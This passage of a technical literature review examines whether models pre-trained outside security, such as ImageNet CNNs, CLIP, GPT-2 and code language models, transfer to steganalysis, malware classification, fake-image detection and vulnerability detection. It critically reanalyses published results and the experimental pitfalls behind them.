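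Choi and colleagues were more cautious about network attacks. All seven studies they reviewed used public datasets of simulated traffic, and they saw no guarantee that convolutional networks would work well on images made from network features. Comparing studies was difficult in several fields. For example, two log detectors both had precision above 95% (over 95% of their alarms were correct), but they were tested on different datasets. Of 16 papers chosen to represent the eight problems, only six released any of their code and only four released any of their prepared data. These papers were chosen partly for their good results, so they can't show how often deep learning succeeds. The review concluded that the literature was "still at an earlier stage of development".

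Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed transfer learning specifically, so they covered weight reuse in more detail. Most of the applications they found were in intrusion detection and malware classification. The malware studies typically turned program files into images and used networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues also saw promise in pre-training on machine code before analysing programs, and in using language models to extract information from security reports.

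Reviews of the literature have found several gaps. Data from a traditional network may not help to protect a network of connected household or industrial devices. Many methods assume that the target has similar numbers of examples of each class. Researchers had mostly tested adaptation methods for intrusion detection with the same attack types in source and target, and Li and colleagues knew of no security method that could handle both shared attack types and new ones. Many methods also need the source data, which an organization may refuse to share because they contain sensitive details.

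Some of the techniques that Li and colleagues suggest for closing these gaps had been tested only outside security. One combines several source domains, and its developers had tried it on product reviews, digits and vehicle counting in images. Expecting it to work on network traffic assumes domain independence without testing it, and Li and colleagues accept that its value for security is an open question.

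### Common flaws in security experiments

Reviews usually take published results at face value. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, instead checked how researchers had obtained them. They chose 30 papers from the previous ten years of four top security conferences and looked for ten pitfalls:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will face |
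| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice, such as test data or later samples |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns shortcuts |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers adjust settings using the test data |
| Inappropriate baseline | There is no proper comparison with simpler or existing methods |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The chosen score hides important errors |
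| Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers neither test in realistic conditions nor discuss the limits of the laboratory |
| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the model itself |

Two reviewers assessed each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. Poor performance measures, lab-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models each affected more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfall instances found. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one pitfall.

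A pitfall doesn't necessarily make a result wrong, so Arp and colleagues ran four case studies to measure the effects. In the first, they trained Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. They then trained the detectors again with malicious apps from Google Play instead. The share of malware caught by one detector, Drebin, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google Play, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from.

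The second case study, which is especially relevant to domain independence, examines VulDeePecker, a recurrent network that looks for vulnerabilities in pieces of source code. Arp and colleagues found that it did worse than a linear classifier that only looked at which groups of three neighbouring symbols were present, even though recurrent networks seem suited to code, which is a sequence. With both set to flag 2.9% of safe code by mistake, the linear classifier caught 96.3% of vulnerable pieces, while VulDeePecker caught 81.8% despite having 18 times as many parameters. VulDeePecker relied on artefacts such as buffer sizes that appeared almost entirely in safe examples, so its good score was weak evidence that methods for sequences carry over to code.

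A third case study examined programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. The data came from a programming contest in which people often pasted the same personal template into every entry, including parts they never used. Removing the unused code from the test files cut the accuracy of two leading methods by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained, the loss was only 6% to 7%. The original models relied heavily on the templates, but the methods could still learn real differences in style.

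The last case study compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector built from 13 small neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. The dataset contained traffic from devices infected by Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. When both methods raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The simulated attack was so easy to detect that the dataset could not show whether a complex detector was worthwhile, though Kitsune might do better on subtler attacks.

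Arp and colleagues did not choose their 30 papers at random, and they took the case studies from fields they had worked in, so their percentages may not hold for all security research. But the papers had passed demanding review at top conferences, so there is little reason to expect the rest of the literature to have far fewer flaws.

### What newer audits add

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar audit, checking 72 papers on large language models from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances of these pitfalls. Three of the researchers, including Arp, also worked on the earlier audit, so the two are not fully independent. The audits also used different lists of pitfalls, so their totals don't show whether research practice has improved.

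Data leakage, where a model's training data include test examples or other information it should not have, was present or likely in 65% of the papers. In more than half of these cases, the reviewers had no direct proof but judged leakage likely because, for example, the test data had been online before the developers collected the training data. Leakage matters particularly for weight reuse, because a model pre-trained on the test examples may reproduce memorized answers instead of transferring knowledge. When Evertz and colleagues put 20% of the test data into the fine-tuning data for vulnerability detection, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of vulnerabilities found, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

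Leakage is common outside security too. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a continuing survey by Kapoor and Narayanan had found it in 294 papers by 2023, and the count has since risen to 648 papers across 30 fields. Part of the increase comes from more searching, so it doesn't mean that leakage has become twice as common.

*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier project that spent more than eight person-years checking nearly 750 papers about AI in security, published between 2013 and 2022. The researchers could run only 46% of the code and other materials supplied, and only 20% of the code repositories they tested gave the published results. Missing files or newer software can cause such failures even when the original result was correct. Still, a reviewer who only copies numbers from papers like these can't know which ones a direct check would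 confirm.

Reviews are more reliable for learning what researchers have tried than for judging how well methods transfer between fields. They show that methods developed for images and language have worked on many security datasets, and that few studies have tested the same trained model in several places. They can't show how often methods borrowed from other fields fail, or how much it helps to reuse weights trained in those fields.

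## Experiments with models first trained outside security

A pre-trained network might end up more accurate on a security task than the same network started from random weights, reach the same accuracy sooner, or need fewer labelled examples. One of these gains can occur without the others. Many published comparisons change the architecture or the input as well as the weights.

### Hidden messages in photographs

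Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary file, often a photograph, and steganalysis tries to detect it. A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and stores each block as 64 numbers that give the strength of coarse and fine patterns. To hide a message, a program slightly changes some of these numbers, preferably where the picture is busy enough to mask the changes. A model that recognizes objects should ignore such changes.

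ALASKA II was a steganalysis contest on Kaggle. Its training data consisted of 75,000 unaltered photographs and three copies of each, with data hidden in each copy by a different method. Specialists had mostly been training networks designed for steganalysis, such as SRNet, from random weights. Nearly all the top entrants instead fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet.

After the contest, Yousfi, Butora and colleagues compared the two approaches in *ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis*. Their score has a maximum of 1 and gives extra weight to detection with few false alarms. SRNet scored 0.923, and five networks pre-trained on ImageNet scored between 0.932 and 0.939. Fine-tuning was also orders of magnitude faster than training a specialized network from scratch.

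The photo-trained networks had different architectures from SRNet, so their weights may not explain the whole difference in scores. SRNet's score had risen from 0.893 to 0.923 when the researchers changed how they trained it, a larger gain than any photo-trained network then added. Photo-trained networks that shrink the picture in their first layers, as many object recognizers do, were generally worse than SRNet, probably because shrinking removes fine detail. When the researchers removed this step from a small photo-trained network, its score rose from 0.921 to 0.935. Yousfi, Butora and colleagues found in *Improving EfficientNet for JPEG Steganalysis* that similar changes significantly improved another family of photo-trained networks, so the best results still depended on knowing what a hidden message looks like.

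The advantage largely disappeared on an older dataset with twice as many photographs per compression level. A photo-trained network had error rates of 5.0% on one hiding method and 1.4% on another, compared with 4.6% and 2.1% for SRNet. On the nsF5 method, the error rates rose to 14.0% for the photo-trained network and 11.5% for SRNet, while a version of SRNet with a part designed for that problem reached 3.8%. Yousfi and colleagues suggested that photo-trained weights mainly reduce the amount of data needed, so their benefit shrinks as the dataset grows.

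Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich (2021), in *How to Pretrain for Steganalysis*, ran a better-controlled test by starting SRNet itself from different weights. They pre-trained it on ImageNet photographs for three tasks: recognizing objects, predicting the file's compression settings, and detecting messages they had hidden in the photographs. They then fine-tuned each network on a separate collection of greyscale photographs. The table shows the average of the false alarm and miss rates, which would be 50% for guessing.

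| Starting weights | Method 1, strong compression | Method 1, light compression | Method 2, strong compression | Method 2, light compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 26.4% |
| Object recognition | 8.2% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 26.8% |
| Compression settings | 9.1% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 34.5% |
| Hidden messages | 5.7% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 23.3% |

Object-recognition weights were slightly worse than random ones in all four tests, which is a mild case of negative transfer. They did save training time, since the pre-trained networks usually made 100 passes through the target data and the randomly initialized one made 400. Their poor performance is hard to reconcile with the idea that photo-trained weights help most when data are scarce, because the training set had only 14,000 unaltered photographs. In the ALASKA II setting, which had more unaltered photographs, object-recognition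 weights did about as well as hidden-message weights.

All three pre-training tasks used ImageNet photographs, so the differences in their results came mainly from the task. The hidden-message task gave the best weights, so for steganalysis a source model from inside the field was better than one from outside it. No one had to label the photographs by hand for this task, since a program can hide random messages in any photograph. About ten passes through the 858,357 photographs were enough. The resulting weights also helped to detect messages hidden directly in pixels instead of in JPEG's stored numbers.

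### Generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images have to recognise images from new generators, for which there may be no labelled examples yet. A network trained on images from one generator can learn marks specific to that generator and miss images from a newer one. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) tries to avoid this by using CLIP, a network pre-trained to match images with text.

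CLIP, with its weights frozen, turns each image into a list of 768 numbers. The detector stores the lists for a set of real images and a set of fakes from a single generator. It compares a new image's list with all of them and gives the image the label of the closest match. Another version trains a linear classifier with only a few hundred weights on the lists. Because training changes so little, the detector has less opportunity to learn one generator's peculiarities.

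*Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) describes a simple CLIP-based detector that achieved top performance on a wide range of generators after training on a few example images, none from the generator under test. More varied examples improved the results, and pre-training CLIP on more data improved them by up to 10%.

The study also found that CLIP's features were largely independent of the faint pixel-level traces that traditional forensic detectors use. This offers some protection against an attacker who disguises those traces, and combining the two kinds of detector could help. The finding also suggests that frozen CLIP features would be a poor basis for steganalysis, which has only faint changes to detect. General image features do not work for every kind of fake, as the mixed results of frozen DINOv2 on fake irises showed.

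### Turning program bytes into pictures

A program file can be drawn as a greyscale picture because each of its bytes is a number from 0 to 255, which can be used as the brightness of a pixel. A conversion program places the pixels in a row from left to right and starts a new row when one is full. Bhodia, Prajapati and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Image-Based Malware Classification*, used rows of 256 pixels, so the height of the picture depended on the size of the file.

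If positions start from 0, byte *p* goes in row ⌊*p*/256⌋ and column *p* mod 256. Byte 1,000 is in row 3, column 232. Its neighbour to the right is byte 1,001, the next in the file, but its neighbour below is byte 1,256. A convolutional network's 3 × 3 filter centred on byte 1,256 covers bytes 999 to 1,001, 1,255 to 1,257 and 1,511 to 1,513. These three groups are together only because the rows are 256 pixels wide. With rows of 300 pixels, byte 1,300 would be below byte 1,000. Bytes 255 and 256 are adjacent in the file but at opposite edges of the picture.

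Vertical neighbours can still be related by chance. A table of 32-byte records in a file produces vertical stripes, because the picture's width of 256 is a multiple of 32 and the same field lines up in every row, while a table of 40-byte records produces slanted ones. A network can learn to recognize either pattern, but the direction of the stripes depends on the width of the picture as well as on the program.

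Networks trained on photos usually also need an input of fixed size. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Static Malware Classification*, Chen (2018) set each image's width according to file size, resized the image to 224 × 224 pixels, and copied the grey values into the three colour channels. A file of 409,600 bytes would start as 800 rows of 512 pixels and end with one pixel for about every eight bytes. This blurs individual instructions and leaves mostly the coarse texture of code, data and empty space. Texture may be enough to sort malware into families, whose members often share large blocks of code, but it is less obviously enough to separate malicious programs from harmless ones.

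Prajapati and Stamp (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of Image-Based Learning Techniques for Malware Classification*, tested whether arranging a file's bytes in two dimensions helps classification. They sorted 26,413 malicious files into 20 families with small convolutional networks. One network used square pictures and identified 89.55% of the files correctly. Another used pictures only one pixel high, which keep the bytes in a single line, and got 89.32%. The networks had different settings, so the comparison is not exact, but folding the bytes into a square seems to have improved accuracy very little.

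Networks first trained on photographs did better in the same study, with 92.16% for VGG-19 and 91.50% for ResNet152. They were far deeper than the networks trained from scratch, which had only two convolutional layers, so the gain could come from depth rather than from training on photographs. A recurrent network that read each program's first 500 instructions instead of a picture reached 90.03%. It was better at recognizing some of the families that the picture-based networks often confused.

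Many studies have examined malware converted into images. In *Security Through the Eyes of AI*, Brosolo, Conti and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 papers from 2018 to 2025, selected partly by citations and the standing of the journal or conference. They say convolutional networks can extract features from program files without help from experts. This supports reusing the method, but it doesn't show whether weights learned from photographs add anything.

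### Do photo-trained weights help with malware pictures?

Chen's results seem to show a clear benefit. He froze a photo-trained network called Inception and retrained only its final layer:

| Task | Photo-trained | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 families in Malimg, a public set of malware pictures | 99.25% | 95.28% |
| Nine families from a Microsoft contest | 98.13% | 94.57% |
| Malicious or harmless | 99.67% | 98.42% |

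But the network trained from scratch was a smaller version of Inception, and it received 28 × 28 pictures, with one sixty-fourth as many pixels as those given to the photo-trained network. Chen had too few malware pictures to train the large version from random weights, and acknowledged that shrinking the pictures may have lost information.

His other results suggest that picture size affected accuracy. He tried simpler classifiers on both sizes, after condensing the larger pictures into 80 to 100 numbers. On the Microsoft data, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 95.73% accurate with the larger pictures and 86.35% accurate with the smaller ones. The accuracy of XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, fell from 96.01% to 90.15%. Both drops are larger than the 3.6-point gap between the two neural networks, so picture size alone could explain the apparent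 benefit of photographs.

A simpler method can also be more accurate than a photo-trained network. Bhodia and colleagues took 54 measurements from each program file, such as the size of its code and the number of sections. Their classifier gave each new file the label of the most similar file in the training set. It separated malicious from harmless files with 99.60% accuracy, compared with 97.61% for a photo-trained ResNet34 network given images of the same files. The gap was larger when the task was to identify a file as harmless or as one of four malware families. The classifier's accuracy was then 99.43%, and the network's was 92.93%.

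The order reversed when the researchers simulated new malware. They trained both systems on the four large families, then tested them on small families absent from the training data, along with harmless programs from a different source. ResNet34 was right 91.17% of the time and the simple classifier 89.00%. ResNet34 caught 79% of the malware and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless programs. The test set had 452 malicious files and 704 harmless ones, so the accuracy gap is about 25 files. Bhodia and colleagues took this as a sign that deep networks generalize better. They may be right, but they did not also train ResNet34 from random weights, so the experiment can't show how much training on photographs helped. New families from one old collection are also an easier test than malware that appears years later.

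Training speed is a more consistent benefit. Farhat and Rammouz (2021), in *Malware classification using transfer learning*, used four photo-trained networks on the Microsoft data. They trained only the new final layers for 15 passes through the data, then fine-tuned the whole network for another 10. All four networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and they were above 94% after one pass. A network similar to VGG16 but with random starting weights eventually reached an accuracy comparable to that of photo-trained VGG16, but it needed more than 75 passes instead of 25.

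Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, provide the fairest comparison, because they trained each of four architectures from both photo-trained and random weights. Besides Malimg, which contains pictures of files, they used two sets of pictures made from other data. One set was made from the permissions that Android apps request, and the other from sequences of API calls, which are requests that a running program makes to Windows. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with photo-trained weights first and random weights second.

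| Architecture | Malimg, 25 families | Android permissions, two classes | API calls, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 95.88% / 94.77% | 69.29% / 36.99% | 69.65% / 44.28% |
| ResNet50 | 95.45% / 95.56% | 67.19% / 67.19% | 61.19% / 40.80% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 91.49% / 94.03% | 68.36% / 66.07% | 72.64% / 26.37% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.55% / 91.60% | 62.75% / 63.01% | 18.41% / 30.85% |

On Malimg, pre-training on photos made essentially no difference to average accuracy, which was 93.84% with it and 93.99% without. But it cut the average training time from 858 seconds to 401, a speed-up of 2.14 times. The speed-up ranged from 1.5 times for DenseNet121 to 4.2 times for ResNet50.

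The other two columns are much less trustworthy. In the Android permissions dataset, 63.02% of the apps are harmless and 36.98% are malicious. A network that called every app malicious would score about 37%, as DenseNet121 did with random weights, and one that called every app harmless would match MobileNetV2. Some of these networks had probably learned nothing useful, in which case DenseNet121's large gain mostly reflects a failed training run. Vhito and colleagues instead interpret the gain as evidence that features from photographs can help even with data of this kind.

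Five of the eight API-call scores are below 50%, although there were only two classes. Reversing every answer of the worst network would raise its accuracy from 18.41% to 81.59%. Such scores can occur if a network labels everything as the rarer class, or if the labels or set-up contain a mistake. The calls themselves contain plenty of information, since XGBoost averaged 97.46% in another experiment in the same study when it used API-call sequences to separate individual malware families from harmless programs. The comparison on API-call images therefore can't show whether weights learned from photographs transfer to such data.

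The malware experiments provide the least evidence on how many labelled files a model needs, although saving labels is the main reason for security teams to reuse weights. Chen, Farhat and Rammouz, and Vhito and colleagues all had thousands of labelled files, and none measured how the benefit changed with fewer. A useful test would be to train a network with and without reused weights on 5, 50 and 500 files per family and compare performance at each size.

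Results on rare families give a rough indication. Farhat and Rammouz report low accuracy on the Simda family even with a photo-trained network, mainly because the Microsoft data contain only 42 Simda files. Chen's results are less promising than they first appear. When every Malimg family counts equally, his photo-trained network found an average of 98.15% of the files in each family, compared with 87.68% for the network trained from scratch. But XGBoost's score on this measure fell almost as much, from 95.97% to 86.37%, just from the switch to small pictures.

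### From text to other kinds of data

Experiments outside security have tested larger changes of data type. Many use transformers, in which each element of a sequence draws information from others through a mechanism called attention. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) took GPT-2, a language model trained on text, and froze its attention and other main layers. For each task, they trained new input and output layers and adjusted a few small components, together about 0.09% of the network in a typical case. Elements of the input could influence each other only through the frozen attention layers.

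The researchers compared text-trained weights with random ones, with weights trained on photographs, and with weights trained only to recall strings of random bits. All the main layers stayed frozen:

| Task | Random | Bits | Text | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring partly hidden bit strings | 75.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluating nested operations on lists | 34.3% | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.4% |
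| Recognizing handwritten digits | 91.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Classifying small photographs | 61.7% | 62.6% | 68.2% | 72.5% |
| The same photographs in grey, one pixel at a time | 36.1% | 36.7% | 38.6% | 43.0% |
| Predicting how a protein folds | 9.3% | 7.8% | 12.7% | 7.5% |

All four scored 100% on a seventh task, a simple logical operation on bits. Text-trained weights beat random ones on each of the other six, so weights can be useful for types of data they weren't trained on. But bit-trained weights did almost as well as text-trained ones on handwritten digits, and random bits contain no facts about language or digits. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something more general, such as an ability to move information between positions in a sequence.

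The choice of source still mattered. Photo-trained weights were best on photographs but worse than random weights on proteins, where text-trained weights were best. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because they consist of separate units with a kind of grammar. If so, shared structure in the data predicts transfer better than format does. Random weights also did surprisingly well, reaching 91.7% accuracy on digits, though a linear classifier on the raw pixels does about equally well. The random-weight result is a reason for caution about Chen's frozen network. Its high accuracy shows that malware pictures remain easy to separate after passing through photo-trained layers, but random layers might have preserved much of the same information.

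Lu and colleagues also found that the frozen text model performed about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. Some of the comparisons favour the frozen model. On small photographs, it scored 72.1% with 36 layers and 68.2% with 12, while the fully trained transformer scored 70.3% with three layers. Larger transformers were hard to train from scratch because they became unstable or overfitted the small datasets. Freezing most of the weights avoided these problems. This could help a security team with little data, even if the model learned nothing about the task from the text itself.

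In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) separated reusing a method from reusing trained weights especially clearly. They trained small transformers to predict the next byte in text, images or audio, using 165 GB of data for each model. A model that predicts bytes well can also compress them well, because a suitable code can store each byte in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that byte. A byte with a predicted probability of ½ takes one bit, while one with a probability of 1/256 takes eight, the same as without compression.

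The researchers then froze the models and used them to compress 1 GB each of text, images and audio from datasets the models had not seen. They measured the compression ratio, which is the size of the compressed data plus the model, divided by the original size, so lower is better. The best audio result was 0.49, compared with 0.54 for FLAC, a compressor designed for audio. On text and images, models trained on the same type of data also beat standard compressors. The architecture and training objective were the same each time, but the researchers had to decide how to arrange images and sound as a sequence of bytes. These results strongly support method reuse across data types.

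The weights transferred much less well. A model could not beat standard compressors on a type of data missing from its training set, so one trained on text, for instance, compressed images poorly. A model trained on all three types compressed each almost as well as a model trained on that type alone, because it had seen all of them in training. But at these sizes, mixed training never beat training on the target type alone, so the other types did not add useful knowledge.

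Large language models, however, can compress kinds of data they were not trained on. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues cite earlier work by Delétang and colleagues, in which models with billions of parameters, trained only on text, compressed images and audio better than PNG and FLAC. The compressed sizes exclude the model itself. A model with one billion parameters takes up 2 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is more than the 1 GB of data it compresses. Small transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained on 1 GB of Wikipedia text were much worse at compressing images and audio. The large models had more parameters and more training data, so either could explain the difference.

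Counting a model's size makes sense for compression, because the recipient needs the model to unpack the data. A security team can store one large model and use it on any number of files, so the result without the size penalty is more relevant to detection. That result suggests that large models trained on text learn some patterns that also apply to other byte sequences. But a model that predicts the next byte well may not recognize an attack. It could predict most of a malicious program accurately, because the program resembles ordinary software, and still miss the few instructions that make it harmful.

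## Tests on unfamiliar programs and devices

A model that finds flaws in software is most useful on software it has not seen. Researchers can test its performance on unfamiliar software by training it on some programs and evaluating it on others. The same design works for cameras, fingerprint readers and chips. The source and target then share a data type and a task, so a large fall in performance is direct evidence against reusing the weights.

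Splitting source code at random gives the training and test sets much more in common than their data type, because functions from the same project, which share names, coding style and helper functions, can end up in both. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found updates that fixed the same mistake in the same way in several functions, some in the training set and others in the test set. In one popular dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set.

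Holding out whole projects removes most of these cues, but not code that one project copied from another. It also does not remove problems that affect the whole dataset, such as wrong labels, because the held-out projects have them too.

### Vulnerable functions in new projects

In *Cross-project transfer representation learning for vulnerable function discovery*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked at the early stage of a software project, when too few functions have labels to train a model. They labelled 457 vulnerable functions by hand and collected over 30,000 non-vulnerable ones from six open-source projects. Their software converts each function into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, and turns the tree into a sequence. A recurrent network learns to recognize vulnerable functions from existing projects, and its representation is then used as input for a new project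 with only a few labels.

These representations predicted vulnerable functions better than traditional code metrics did, both within a project and across projects. This is encouraging for weight reuse, but code metrics are a weak baseline and six projects are a small sample.

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) tested published detectors on real-world code, both with their original trained weights and after retraining. With the original weights, the F1 score fell by about 73% on average. After retraining on real-world code, it was still about 54% below the published results. VulDeePecker had reached 85% in its published tests but scored only about 15% on one collection of real code after retraining. Training on local labels therefore recovered only part of the loss, and the original tests had overstated the performance of both the trained weights and the methods.

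*DiverseVul* (2023) merged a new dataset with five older ones to get 523,956 C and C++ functions, 7.9% of them labelled vulnerable. It tested models on a random split and on 95 projects kept out of training. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) repeated both tests with VulGNN, a small network that takes a graph of the code's structure as input. The table gives F1 scores.

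| Model | Random split | Unseen projects |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, pre-trained on ordinary text | 35.0% | 4.4% |
| CodeBERT, pre-trained on code | 37.9% | 11.9% |
| CodeT5 Small, pre-trained on code | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| CodeT5 Small, with extra weight on vulnerable examples | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| VulGNN | 40.4% | 18.2% |

Every model lost more than half its score on unseen projects. CodeT5 Small, with 60 million weights, beat VulGNN, with 1.1 million, on the random split but not on unseen projects. Pre-training on code seems to have helped CodeBERT most on unseen projects, but this was not a general pattern. T5 Base scored 9.7% on unseen projects, while CodeT5 Base, which was pre-trained on code, scored 9.1%.

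Part of the drop occurs because a detector's F1 falls when vulnerable functions are rarer, even if it recognizes them equally well. The published error rates imply that only about 3.6% of the functions in the unseen projects were vulnerable. If 7.9% had been vulnerable, the weighted CodeT5 Small would have scored about 22.5% instead of 17.2%, which is still less than half its score on the random split.

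The models also found a smaller share of vulnerable functions on unseen projects when compared at similar false-alarm rates. On the random split, the unweighted CodeT5 Small found 42.2% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others. On unseen projects, the weighted version found 17.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

### Tests with cleaner labels

Most of these datasets get their labels from security fixes, counting the old version of any function a fix changed as vulnerable. But a fix often changes harmless functions too, for example to pass an extra value to the function that had the flaw. Ding and colleagues compared manual checks of several datasets. In BigVul, one of the most widely used, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were, compared with 60% in DiverseVul.

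They built a stricter dataset called PrimeVul. It labels a function vulnerable only if a fix changed nothing else, or if the official description of the flaw points to that function. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct. The researchers also removed copies, trained on the oldest 80% of the data and tested on the newest 10%. These are the F1 scores of three models:

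| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |

The middle column tests weight reuse, which failed almost completely. Retraining raised the scores a great deal, but to no more than about a third of those on BigVul, so most of the original success did not come from a general ability to find flaws. The experiment can't show how much unfamiliar projects contributed to the drop, because PrimeVul splits its data by date, so one project can appear in both training and test sets. The labels, the duplicates and the share of vulnerable functions also changed.

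*Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports a much smaller drop between the same two datasets, BigVul and PrimeVul, from 91% to 87% for CodeBERT and from 94.7% to 89.1% for UniXcoder. It attributes the improvement partly to clean, diverse and balanced training data. But PrimeVul is built partly from fixes in BigVul, so the two datasets are not independent. CodeBERT's 91% on BigVul is also far above the 62.9% that Ding and colleagues measured, so the two studies probably tested the model differently. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found substantial and inconsistent drops between independently built datasets.

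The label may also depend on code that the model never receives. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable in three popular datasets and confirmed that 151 were. For all 151, they needed information from outside the function to tell that it was vulnerable. One function, for example, divides by a number supplied by its caller. The program crashes if that number is zero, but there is no flaw if every caller checks the number first. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, the researchers could invent a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

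The same function can be vulnerable in one project and safe in another, which makes the joint error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound large. More training data would not solve this, but giving the model the surrounding code might.

Risse and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that used only how often each word occurred in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector, so that dataset may contain fewer such shortcuts. The experiment shows that a classifier can score high on BigVul without understanding how the code works, though it doesn't prove that the published detectors relied on word counts.

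### Separating the project from the flaw

Shortcuts that run through a whole dataset can raise scores even on held-out projects. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) tested models on unseen projects within BigVul. F1 fell from 86.3% to 76.7% for UniXcoder and from 84.0% to 71.4% for LineVul, another pre-trained model. The lower scores are still several times higher than those on DiverseVul's unseen projects. Given BigVul's labels and the success of word counts, they are weak evidence that the models can find flaws in new software.

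The same study tested DeepDFA, a network modelled on data-flow analysis, which traces how values move through a program. Its F1 fell by only 1.9 points on unseen projects, from 70.5% to 68.6%. Data flow follows the same rules in every C program, so this fits the idea that a model transfers better when it relies on what a program does rather than on how a particular team writes code. But a small drop is not enough reason to choose a model, because UniXcoder still scored higher than DeepDFA on the unseen projects, and combining the two gave the best result, 78.1%, despite a drop of 11.8 points.

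The loss also depends on which projects are used for testing. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) found that F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 lower on average when test projects were absent from training, and 0.32 lower in the worst case. LineVul's results varied widely across five sets of held-out projects.

The names programmers choose are one project-specific cue. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) trained simple models on the video software FFmpeg and tested them on QEMU, which emulates computers. Their score for ranking vulnerable functions above others fell from about 0.64 on a random split to between 0.42 and 0.44 on QEMU. Replacing the names raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.03, so names explain little of the loss, at least for models this simple.

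Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) designed a stricter test in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*. They used 8,065 pairs, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version, so a model can't succeed by recognizing the project or the kind of function. They held out whole projects from training, then recent flaws from the remaining data, and then flaws that programmers had fixed in a new way. The table shows how often a fine-tuned CodeBERT classified both members of a pair correctly.

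| Test pairs | Both correct |
|---|---|
| Familiar projects, dates and kinds of fix | 39.5% |
| New kinds of fix | 22.5% |
| Flaws disclosed in 2024 | 19.8% |
| Unseen projects | 18.9% |

On unseen projects, the model's accuracy for single functions was 51.7%, hardly better than guessing, and it wrongly flagged 50.7% of the repaired functions. The test included only about 148 pairs from unseen projects and about 121 from recent flaws, so the small difference between these two groups could be due to chance. The gap between either group and the familiar code is much larger.

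Guessing at random for each function would get 25% of pairs right. Ievtushenko and colleagues interpret results below that as a sign that the model systematically misjudges repairs, but a simpler explanation is that the two versions look so similar that the model usually gives both the same answer, which is always wrong for one of them. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found this tendency in 64 of the 68 language models they tested.

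The study by Ievtushenko and colleagues also shows why distance between domains is a poor guide to error. They measured the distance from each test function to its nearest training example in the representation of a CodeBERT model they had not fine-tuned. The recent flaws were furthest away on average, at 0.71, compared with about 0.65 for unseen projects and 0.49 for familiar code. Yet accuracy was higher on the recent flaws, at 57.4%, than on unseen projects. In the fine-tuned model's representation, repaired functions from unseen projects were slightly closer to the average vulnerable training example than to the average repaired one. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar conventions and library calls caused this.

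### Function boundaries in machine code

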